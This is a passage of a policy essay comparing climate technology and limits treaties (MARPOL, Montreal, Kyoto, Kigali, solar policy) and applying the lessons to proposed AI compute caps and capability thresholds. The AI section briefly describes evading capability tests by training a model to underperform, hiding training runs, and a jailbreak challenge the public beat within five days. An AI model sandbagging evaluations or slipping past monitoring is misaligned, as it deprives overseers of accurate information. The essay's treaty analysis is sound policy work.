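Battaglini and Harstad model who will join an agreement, assuming that members keep to their caps, while the compliance model covers whether a given set of members will keep their promises. Regulating technology is therefore more useful if cheating is the main danger, provided that countries can observe one another's investment. If they can't, the compliance model doesn't apply as it stands.

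### Deeper commitments or more signatures

A longer treaty can make its members invest more, but it doesn't attract new ones if its length is fixed in advance. Compliance technology likewise helps existing members make deeper commitments. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, a treaty can both gain members and deepen their commitments. Each member of a ten-country treaty cuts its energy use by ten times as much as it would alone, compared with three times as much in a three-country treaty.

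Shallow promises can attract more members without any such threat. In the shallow treaty of 21 countries from the first section, each member gets a payoff of 38, compared with 2 in the deep treaty of three countries. The smaller promises are also easier to keep, because countries comply if they value the next period's payoff at least 5 per cent as much as the current one.

These signatures are valuable only if the countries joined because the terms were shallow. If the same 21 would have joined a deep treaty anyway, each would have received 200. Harstad argues that this helps explain why a shallow design suited Paris better than Kyoto. In the 1990s, fewer countries were important for climate policy, and more of them were committed to taking part whatever the terms. By the 2010s, it had become important to attract emerging economies, and some of Kyoto's members no longer wanted binding cuts.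 His explanation is plausible, but as he acknowledges, two treaties provide very little evidence.

A shallow treaty could become deeper if its members build clean capacity that lets them keep larger promises. Under the Paris Agreement, they can make such promises every five years. But if governments expect more clean capacity to bring demands for larger emissions cuts at the next update, they have a reason to build less of it.

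## What technology agreements have achieved in practice

Real treaties can test these models, but governments choose which kind of treaty to sign. If they sign technology agreements mainly where cooperation is easy, those agreements will look more stable even if centring on a technology does not make them so.

Technology agreements could last more often than limits agreements simply because governments use them for easier problems. Suppose that 80 per cent of treaties on easy problems last and 20 per cent of treaties on hard problems do, whether they are technology or limits agreements. If governments sign ten technology agreements, eight of them on easy problems, and ten limits agreements, eight of them on hard problems, then on average 68 per cent of the technology agreements and 32 per cent of the limits agreements will last.

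This selection problem is smaller when governments have tried more than one approach to the same issue, as they have with oil pollution from ships and with a group of gases used in refrigeration.

### Oil tankers

Oil tankers used to wash out their tanks with seawater and dump the oily mixture at sea. They also filled empty tanks with seawater for balance and later discharged it. Governments held their first conference on the problem in 1926. According to Barrett, they never signed the agreement it produced, and a second one, from 1935, never entered into force. A third entered into force after 1954, but neither it nor its 1962 and 1969 amendments made much difference.

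de Coninck, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *International technology-oriented agreements to address climate change*, describe what went wrong. The 1954 convention required ships to record their ballasting, tank cleaning and discharges. Enforcement was up to the country where a ship was registered, which usually wasn't the country that suffered from the oil. Owners could also move their ships to a more lenient register.

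In the 1970s governments changed their approach. The United States threatened to set its own equipment standards and close its ports to ships that didn't meet them. In 1978 other governments agreed to strengthen MARPOL, a convention they had negotiated in 1973. Tankers needed separate tanks for ballast water, and their crews had to wash the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. The rules took effect in 1983, and 119 countries had joined the convention by the time de Coninck and colleagues wrote.

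A port inspector can see whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, but not whether it dumped oil last week. Because the new rules required these tanks, the countries that suffered from the pollution could enforce them themselves and turn away ships that did not comply.

Suppose the equipment costs a shipowner 3 and the ship calls at ten ports, each worth 0.5 to the owner. If five ports require the equipment, the owner does better to avoid them, but if seven do, the owner does better to install it. The remaining ports can then require it too without losing that ship's business. Barrett describes this as a tipping point, and de Coninck and colleagues report that the number of tankers with the equipment grew rapidly once enough countries had ratified.

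Some critics of Barrett's theory doubt that a tipping point can exist for a technology such as carbon capture, which always costs more than the alternative. The separate ballast tanks also cost more, but they spread because ports could shut out ships without them. Carbon capture is mainly used in coal-fired power stations, which can't be shut out in the same way because they stay in one place and countries rarely trade electricity.

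If the three remaining ports stay lenient, the owner of a ship that trades only between them has no reason to install anything. De Coninck and colleagues cite evidence that many substandard ships still operate and that some of the pollution has moved to countries with weaker enforcement.

The American threat is the main rival explanation for MARPOL's success. Without it, the equipment rules might have failed as the 1935 treaty did. But the United States would have found it much harder to exclude ships for breaking discharge limits, because inspectors would have had to prove what had happened at sea. MARPOL's success probably depended on both the threat and the decision to regulate equipment.

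Separate ballast tanks are a relatively expensive way to keep a given amount of oil out of the sea, and a treaty that requires particular equipment may discourage people from inventing something better. The rules did change, though, and later required double hulls.

MARPOL is good evidence that equipment can be easier to police than behaviour. It is weaker evidence about pivotal technologies, because shipowners installed segregated ballast tanks to keep access to ports, and the tanks did not make dumping oil unprofitable.

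### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its success is hard to credit to either kind of agreement. The treaty sets limits and deadlines, but Barrett argues that these were a means of changing technology. De Coninck and colleagues classify only its fund for developing countries as a technology agreement.

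Three things probably account for most of its success: a threat to restrict trade, the availability of substitutes, and the fund.

The treaty bans trade between members and non-members in the chemicals and in products that contain them. Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because the ban would benefit members by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Negotiators also planned to ban trade in products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as some electronics. They dropped this plan after experts judged it impracticable.

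Cheap substitutes were available, and the companies that made the old chemicals were in the best position to make the new ones, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

Developing countries still refused to join because of the cost. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as converting factories, training staff and paying patent royalties. Rich countries pledged $2.1 billion for 1991 to 2005, or about $140 million a year.

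The order of events helps separate these effects. Industrialised countries ratified quickly, before the fund existed, so the fund can't explain why they joined. The treaty included the trade ban from the start, but developing countries held out until they were offered money, so the threat of lost trade was apparently not enough for them. That threat may have grown stronger by 1990, however, because each new member reduced the market open to outsiders. No country was offered the fund without also facing the trade ban, so we can't tell from this history whether money alone would have worked.

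The ozone problem was also unusually favourable to agreement. Barrett notes that ozone loss harms every country and that the damage, mainly deaths from skin cancer, was large compared with the modest cost of the substitutes. He still thinks that the treaty's design made a huge difference, and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. The problem and the design can both have mattered, because the benefits gave governments a reason to accept strong enforcement. That makes it hard to know how the same design would work where the benefits are smaller relative to the costs. De Coninck and colleagues point out that a fund paying the equivalent costs for greenhouse gases would have to be orders of magnitude larger.

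### Kyoto's record

Kyoto's caps required an average cut of about 5 per cent. The table shows how far each country's emissions had changed by 2005 from its base year, usually 1990. The figures, which Barrett took from the United Nations, leave out forests and land use.

| Country or group | Kyoto cap, relative to base year | Change in emissions by 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States (did not ratify) | −7% | +16.3% |
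| Canada | −6% | +25.3% |
| New Zealand | 0% | +24.7% |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% |
| European Community | −8% | −1.5% |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% |

Canada and New Zealand ratified the Kyoto Protocol but increased their emissions by more than the United States, which had not ratified it. Russia and Ukraine were far below their caps because their emissions had fallen as their old industries declined, not because of Kyoto. The treaty gave them more permits than they needed.

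These figures are a weak test, because the caps did not apply until 2008. The countries that kept their caps eventually met them, some by buying permits. But Barrett had warned that buying surplus permits from countries like Russia might leave global emissions no lower than without a treaty.

Kyoto's penalty for missing a cap was also easy to avoid. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own next cap, so it could ask for one high enough to offset the penalty.

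The Montreal Protocol has probably done more for the climate than Kyoto, because the chemicals it phased out are also greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 study by Guus Velders and colleagues, which estimated that Montreal had already reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. This comparison is generous to Kyoto, because it uses the cuts Kyoto would have achieved if every country had taken part and complied.

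### The Kigali Amendment

Some substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, most importantly hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first tried to control HFCs under the Kyoto Protocol, which counted them with carbon dioxide towards a single emissions limit, and later under the Montreal Protocol.

Under Kyoto, a rich country could pay for emissions cuts in a developing country and count them towards its own cap. This created a market in credits for eliminating HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate by Michael Wara that paying directly to eliminate the gas would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. Manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. De Coninck and colleagues point out that this gave them a reason to keep making the refrigerant, which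 the Montreal Protocol was meant to phase out.

In 2008 Barrett suggested moving HFCs and two other groups of industrial gases into a separate agreement modelled on Montreal. Governments did something close to this for HFCs in 2016, when they amended the Montreal Protocol itself at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda. The Kigali Amendment commits members to cut production and consumption of HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent by the late 2040s. Developing countries have later deadlines and can get help from the Multilateral Fund. A ban on trade in HFCs with non-members is due to start in 2033. More than 150 countries have ratified the amendment. The United States, which never ratified Kyoto, did so in 2022.

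The Kigali Amendment had advantages that the Kyoto Protocol lacked in 1997. Better substitutes for HFCs were becoming available, American chemical companies supported the amendment, and the Montreal Protocol had been running for almost 30 years. Most of the amendment's effect is still to come, because most developing countries had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024 but don't have to reduce it until 2029.

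Kigali still sets limits, but it gives HFCs their own schedule, supported by a fund and a trade ban. The comparison is therefore better evidence for narrow treaties with strong incentives than for replacing limits with technology.

### Four types of technology agreement

de Coninck and colleagues reviewed 13 existing agreements and three proposals, and sorted them into four types. The table gives an example of each and their general assessment.

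| Type of agreement | Example | Likely effect on emissions by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing knowledge and coordinating | Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum | Limited |
| Joint research, development and demonstration | ITER fusion reactor | Limited, unless something else leads countries to adopt the results |
| Transferring technology to poorer countries | Montreal's Multilateral Fund | Limited, unless the funding is large |
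| Requiring or rewarding the use of a technology | MARPOL | Possibly large, but only in the sector concerned |

They conclude that only the last type could replace a policy on emissions, and that it would usually work better alongside one.

The Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, which the United States launched in 2003 to promote carbon capture, is typical of the first type. It started with 13 countries and grew to more than 20, including China and Saudi Arabia. It was stable but shallow, like the Framework Convention on Climate Change. Members had to do little more than send delegates to two meetings a year. The forum may have built trust between officials, but de Coninck and colleagues could not identify a clear effect on research.

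Joint research requires more of governments, and its record is mixed. In July 1980 the United States, Japan and West Germany agreed to build a plant called SRC-II that would turn coal into liquid fuel. The United States would pay half the cost of about $1.5 billion, and the other two would pay a quarter each. Oil prices then stabilised, the Reagan administration cut the budget, and the project ended.

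In Hoel and de Zeeuw's models, members keep paying for research because it would stop if they left. The American withdrawal did stop SRC-II, but by then the United States no longer wanted the fuel enough to pay for it. The threat of losing the research deters a country from leaving in the hope of getting it for free, but not from leaving because it has lost interest.

The fusion project ITER survived changes in its membership, perhaps because it had more partners. It began in 1985 with four and had seven when de Coninck and colleagues wrote. The European Union, as host, agreed to pay five elevenths of the cost, and the others one eleventh each. But the partners argued for years over the site, and settled the dispute only by promising Japan 20 per cent of the research staff and a research facility of its own.

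CERN, the European physics laboratory, has been more successful. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. This seems to have worked better than asking for contributions to each project. When CERN sought separate funding for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, too few countries contributed, and in 1996 it had to accept a tight budget. De Coninck and colleagues suggest that budgets negotiated project by project may be vulnerable to free-riding.

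CERN also illustrates the selection problem. Joint research appears to work best when it is fundamental and has not yet attracted commercial interests. Countries have less reason to fight over a new particle than over a better battery, so CERN's stability is weak evidence of whether rivals could share a valuable technology.

### What the patent record adds

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mainly rich energy-consuming countries, runs research partnerships known as Implementing Agreements. De Coninck and colleagues counted 35, on subjects ranging from wind power to nuclear fusion. In all of them, countries divide up the work and each pays for its own part. About half also have a common fund, though most of that money went on administration and sharing information. The agreement on bioenergy, for example, had a research budget of only $1.36 million in 2005.

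An OECD working paper, *International Technology Agreements for Climate Change*, tested whether such agreements lead to more joint research. It used patents in seven technologies from 33 countries between 1970 and 2009 to measure co-invention, in which inventors from different countries work on the same patented invention. Membership significantly increased co-invention. The paper estimates that extending membership to other countries would increase co-invention by about 90 per cent for wind power and fuel cells, and by more for biofuels, solar panels and carbon capture.

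This doesn't contradict de Coninck and colleagues, who thought the partnerships improved coordination without adding much money. If membership raised two countries' joint inventions from ten to 19, the extra nine might not have existed without it, or their inventors might have made them separately. The number of joint inventions also doesn't show whether anyone used them.

Selection could inflate the 90 per cent figure as well. Countries whose scientists already work together are more likely to join a partnership, and they would probably have shared more patents anyway. The estimate is least certain for countries that have chosen to stay out, since they may have less to gain from joining.

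### The Breakthrough Agenda

The most ambitious recent effort is the Breakthrough Agenda, which governments launched at the Glasgow climate conference in 2021. They aim to make clean technologies the most affordable, accessible and attractive option in each major sector and region by 2030. Such technologies are close to what economists mean by pivotal technologies, but the agenda does not commit its members to pay for or adopt any particular one.

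A presentation by the Breakthrough Agenda (2025) lists 61 countries as supporters, which together make up more than 80 per cent of the world economy. Such numbers warrant some caution. About 60 countries joined a renewable energy coalition after the 2002 Johannesburg summit, and their partners reported more than 200 projects, but de Coninck and colleagues could not tell how many of those would have happened without the coalition.

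The IEA and the Climate High-Level Champions, who promote climate action on behalf of the UN's climate conferences, report on the agenda every year. In 2024 they found notable progress in some sectors, according to the IEA's *International collaboration has delivered in some high emissions sectors*, but said that countries needed to do much more to reach their 2030 goals. The 2025 edition introduced "success statements" defining what good collaboration would look like in each sector. The agenda's earlier achievements are hard to judge because it had no such statements until its fourth year.

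The 2026 report examines action plans for six sectors, drawn up around the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, and reaches a similar conclusion. According to the IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration*, many countries remain committed to working together, but turning ambition into results is still a challenge. The report argues that countries can't overcome some barriers alone, and the IEA says these include incompatible standards, weak demand, lack of finance and missing infrastructure.

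That is a reasonable case for cooperation, but it does not show that the Breakthrough Agenda has produced that cooperation. Clean technology has spread quickly since 2021, but much of the growth came from policies that governments had adopted for their own reasons.

### Solar power and electric cars

Solar power became cheap largely through a succession of national programmes, which *Diffusion of Clean Technologies* (Dugoua and Noailly, 2026) traces back to the oil crises of the 1970s. The United States spent about $1.7 billion on solar research between 1974 and 1981, and the cost of panels fell to a fifth of its earlier level. The Reagan administration then cut the funding, as it did for SRC-II. Japan continued its own programme, and in 1994 it began paying households to put panels on their roofs. By 2000 Japan was the world's largest solar market.

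That year Germany began guaranteeing a fixed price for solar electricity. Manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and China was the largest producer by 2007. When European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, China created a large market at home. It now has almost half of the world's solar capacity, and 27 countries each get more than 10 per cent of their electricity from solar.

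No treaty obliged these governments to take over solar research from one another, and different election results or oil prices might have interrupted it. But the lack of a joint project had one advantage, since the research could continue in Japan, whereas the American withdrawal from SRC-II ended that project for all three partners.

Germany's generosity is hard to explain with the free-riding models. Dugoua and Noailly cite Todd Gerarden's estimate that 88 per cent of the solar adoption due to German-induced innovation between 2010 and 2015 was outside Germany. If adoption is a rough guide to who benefited, Germany received only about an eighth of the gain. It may have hoped to build an export industry, or not expected so much of the benefit to go abroad.

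Electric cars followed a similar path. Norway, which had no car industry to object, taxed petrol and diesel cars heavily and exempted electric ones. By 2024 more than 90 per cent of new cars there were electric. China combined subsidies with support for battery makers, and battery costs fell by more than 90 per cent between 2010 and 2020. More than 17 million electric cars were sold worldwide in 2024, over a fifth of all new cars.

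A technology can be pivotal in one country and not yet in another. In China, two thirds of the electric cars sold were already cheaper than comparable petrol models, so many buyers no longer needed a subsidy or a treaty to prefer them. Battery-electric cars still cost about 20 per cent more than comparable petrol cars in Germany and nearly 30 per cent more in the United States.

International agreements played some part. European Union rules on carbon dioxide from cars gave manufacturers a predictable market, though the EU can enforce its rules in a way that ordinary treaties can't. Open trade also made cheap Chinese solar panels available around the world. Dugoua and Noailly cite evidence that American tariffs raised solar prices in the United States by about 10 per cent relative to other markets after 2014, and by 20 per cent after 2018, which reduced adoption. The United States, the European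 Union and Canada have since put tariffs on Chinese electric cars, some as high as 100 per cent. An agreement to keep these markets open might now do more for adoption than another research partnership.

Although national policy succeeded, a technology treaty might still have helped. Solar panels took about 30 years to go from the first prototypes to the market, and another 25 to supply 1 per cent of electricity in Spain and Germany. If governments had shared the early costs, this might have happened sooner. Cheap clean technology has also not been enough to bring emissions down. The Breakthrough Agenda acknowledged in 2025 that they were still rising worldwide. A country can build solar panels and go on burning coal, which a limits agreement would address directly.

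### Hydrogen

Hydrogen made with clean electricity could replace coal in steelmaking, but it has not become cheap and widely used as solar power has. Dugoua and Noailly report that more than 99 per cent of the world's hydrogen still comes from fossil fuels without carbon capture. Clean hydrogen costs about $3 to $11 per kilogram, compared with $1 to $3 for hydrogen made from fossil fuels. Companies have announced more than 500 gigawatts of clean hydrogen plants for 2030, but only about 20 gigawatts have secured financing.

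Part of the difficulty is that clean hydrogen producers need customers and pipelines, while customers won't convert their factories until they can count on a supply. Solar panels avoided much of this problem because people could install a few at a time and connect them to an existing grid. Shared standards and joint commitments to buy clean hydrogen might help. The IEA's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025* (2025) argues that countries can work together to set common standards and pool demand in ways that would be nearly impossible alone.

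In 2003 the United States launched a weaker kind of agreement, an international partnership on hydrogen, alongside the carbon capture forum. De Coninck and colleagues found that it mostly organised meetings where countries shared knowledge. It did not commit anyone to buy clean hydrogen or to pay its extra cost, which is still the main obstacle two decades later.

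## AI agreements that limit present capabilities

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model states may build, so there is no record to examine like Kyoto's or Montreal's. Researchers have drafted several detailed proposals, most of which would regulate the computing power, or compute, used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting it until it performs better. They measure the compute used in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation.

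### A ban above a fixed amount of compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking until developers know how to do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they think the halt might have to last for decades. Their draft sets these rules:

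| Compute in a training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only listed techniques |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

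The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips without monitoring, but larger clusters have to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and about 100 weeks to reach $10^{24}$.

The proposed cap on training compute is lower than what developers already use. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The agreement would still let people use existing models.

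The United States and China would run the treaty together, each with a veto, and other countries could join. Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this gives countries a reason to join that an emissions cap doesn't. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. That threat might deter a small country, but it's hard to believe anyone would carry it out against the United States or China.

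Those two would have to comply mostly because they wanted to. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because, if its developers couldn't control it, it would kill them along with everyone else. A government certain of this would not want to cheat, but a less certain one might. Suppose it values success at 20 and a catastrophe at −100. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, it can expect to gain 8 by going ahead, but at 20 per cent it can expect to lose 4.

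Even a government that feared a catastrophe might break the cap if it thought its rival was about to, since holding back would no longer protect it. Among governments that take the danger seriously, the cap is therefore closer to the coordination game in Barrett's switching treaty than to an emissions treaty, and each needs assurance that the others are complying. A government that doesn't would still be tempted to break the cap, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

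### A pause only if the risk is too high

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less demanding treaty. Models above a compute threshold would need audits during development, and developers would have to stop only if the auditors found the risk unacceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, would set and revise the threshold and carry out the most sensitive tests. Private auditors could check a company's security and risk management.

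An agreement that restricts governments only if an audit goes badly should be easier for them to sign than a ban. But inspectors would have to judge how risky a model is, which is harder than counting chips. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe.

It also matters who tests the models. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings, and a government may give that access only to its own institute. China, for example, would then have to trust an American institute that cleared an American model, even though the institute would know that a pause could put the United States behind. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they leave the pause itself to the country where the developer works.

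### Why a compute cap loosens with age

A compute cap becomes less effective as technology improves, because developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing. An emissions cap does not weaken in this way, and better technology makes it cheaper to meet.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. The future rate could easily be different, so the table also shows a sixfold annual gain in efficiency. "Effective training" means the compute a developer would have needed at the start to get the same result.

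| Age of the cap | Effective training it allows at a gain of 3 times a year | At a gain of 6 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 times the original | 6 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 216 times |
| 4 years | 81 times | 1,296 times |

A developer who stayed within the $10^{24}$ FLOP cap could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. The monitoring would fail later, after a little over four years at the slower rate or about two and a half at the faster one. By then, a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP would achieve what a run at the cap achieves at the start, and anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could complete such a run in a week.

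Progress is also uneven. According to the same 2024 study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body might get little warning of the next such invention. A limit on training also doesn't cover improvements that don't involve training, such as better prompting or spending more compute on each question.

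Regular reviews would help keep a cap from loosening as efficiency improves. Under one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues describe, states would review the threshold at least once a year. Under another, they would review it as often as every couple of months. If efficiency triples each year, a cap becomes three times looser between annual reviews, but only about 20 per cent looser over two months.

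Reviews work only if the parties agree to act on them. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower the threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. This favours whichever of them wants a weaker treaty, because it only has to withhold approval. Negotiators could reverse this by writing yearly reductions in the threshold into the treaty, much as the Kigali Amendment schedules cuts in HFCs. The two governments would then have to agree to stop the reductions. However, negotiators would have to guess the rate in advance, and if they guessed too high, the treaty would eventually ban harmless work.

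Scher and colleagues instead try to slow the advances that weaken a training cap over time. Their draft agreement bans research on making general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, designing better AI chips, and training a model across many small sites. If the ban reduced the yearly gain in training efficiency from 3 times to 1.5 times, a two-year-old cap would allow 2.25 times as much effective training as it did originally, instead of 9 times.

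Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. To monitor research, they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and auditors inside companies. Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points.

Experts also disagree about where a threshold should start. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. Threefold progress each year would take more than eight years to cover that range.

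### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A treaty could avoid this kind of ageing by limiting dangerous abilities directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives as examples an AI system's ability to copy itself without help or to carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Such a limit would not loosen as training became more efficient. In principle, it would never need lifting, because it would ban only what is dangerous.

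AI capabilities are hard to measure. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and by the time it can be tested, a dangerous model already exists. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can also change the result considerably. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since an AI that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

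Capability tests also become outdated as models improve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent at its release in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Once the best models all score near the maximum, a test can't distinguish a model that has just passed a limit from one that is far beyond it. A treaty that relied on FrontierMath Tier 4 would have needed a new test after 14 months.

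Replacing a test means negotiating again over what counts as dangerous. Finke expects disagreement over which abilities are valuable enough to leave unrestricted, and points out that no one has yet defined capability levels that would withstand deliberate evasion. For example, a company could train a model to do badly on the official test. A developer can't disguise the size of a training run in this way, but could hide the run itself.

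### How a cap would end

Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties to see when they end. None specifies conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a member can leave early.

Several states have left arms control treaties. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences and had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to develop such defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but compliance has been less stable than membership. Members have accused one another of breaking it, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation.

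Finke recommends a five-year agreement among NATO members and China to cap training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The four months are based on the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, which is about that long. A member that saw an outsider start building could therefore be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice, which could leave the member bound for another eight months. Their draft also requires a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters. This would discourage leaving, but a government determined to leave might ignore the rule.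 Finke would remove the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries spent five years working up to the same limit, the United States would probably lose so short a lead. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, and estimate that China would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. An American government might therefore see little to gain from pausing alone and a good deal to lose from a joint cap, unless it was worried about the technology itself.

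If an AI cap had a fixed end date, companies would prepare to expand as soon as it ended, whereas countries may hold back on clean power as a climate treaty nears its end. Finke warns that members of the AI agreement might then have to restrict the companies' preparations as well.

### Raising the cap when safety research succeeds

Members could instead agree to raise the cap once they were ready for more powerful AI. Finke calls this "progress in preparedness", which includes research on making AI safe as well as society's defences against cyberattacks and sudden unemployment. The table gives Finke's grades for this and four other conditions.

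| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Preparedness gets the best grade for reflecting the risk, which Finke considers the most important quality. It also combines the two kinds of agreement by tying a limit on present capabilities to a future technology. It would give countries and companies that want more powerful AI a reason to fund safety research.

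How well this works depends on who gains when the cap goes up. Suppose the research costs 12 and a higher cap is worth 10 to each of two countries. Neither would pay for the research alone, but they could split the cost evenly and gain 4 each. The condition doesn't oblige them to share the cost, though, and each might wait for the other. A country that expected to fall behind under a higher cap could refuse to accept that the research had succeeded. A large AI company might pay for the research itself, but it would also have a strong incentive to meet the letter of the condition as cheaply as possible.

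The grade of "medium" for verification looks too high. Members might ask a council of experts to decide when to raise the cap, but governments could disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. They might require mathematical proof that a system is safe, but many developers think such proofs are unachievable. Or they could rely on practical tests. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of an AI system. Many succeeded in some of the ten test cases, but nobody succeeded in all of them. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days, so a treaty that had accepted the first result would have raised its cap too early.

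The research may also fail. If it took decades, the cap would stay in force while its members' views of the risk changed, and some would probably leave. Finke therefore doesn't recommend writing a specific test into the treaty at the start. Giving an organisation five years to develop the conditions seems sensible, but it postpones the hardest negotiation until the agreement is about to expire.

### The case for limits

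A compute cap's main advantage is that states could begin to check compliance with it now. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a fair-sized town. Companies also tend to announce their large sites. Scher speculates that about three factories produce the main component of nearly all AI chips, which would make new chips fairly easy to track.

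Smaller sites are harder to find, and it is also harder to establish what a chip is being used for. Inspectors would have to stay at data centres until engineers can reliably check chip use from a distance or build the limit into the chips. As under MARPOL, the equipment is easier to inspect than its use. But MARPOL's separate ballast tanks made some oil dumping unnecessary, while declaring a data centre does not stop its chips from running a banned program.

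Checking compliance may also become harder if states wait. As long as no existing model is dangerous, inspectors only have to look for the training of new ones. Once a dangerous model exists, they also have to monitor how people use it, which Scher and colleagues say might be impossible. A treaty that waited for a better safety method could therefore arrive too late for a simple cap to work.

Supporters can also argue that a cap doesn't require states to predict which safety method will succeed, whereas states in a technology agreement might spend years on the wrong one. But a compute cap still depends on the prediction that powerful AI will go on needing enormous amounts of computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach to AI might need far less, in which case their treaty would no longer work. States could revise the cap if the prediction proved wrong, provided they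 noticed in time and none of them vetoed the change.

Under a cap, countries give up whatever benefits more capable AI would have brought. Scher contrasts the market for CFCs around the time of the Montreal Protocol, roughly $10 billion, with Nvidia's $4 trillion value in 2025. The contrast exaggerates the difference because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company. It still suggests that governments would face much stronger opposition from industry than they did over CFCs, which also had cheap substitutes.

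### What governments agreed in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two presidents were due to discuss AI again at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

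The dialogue is a weak form of sharing. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to keep human judgement in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he hoped to prevent misunderstandings. Neither country has promised to share a particular method or adopt one.

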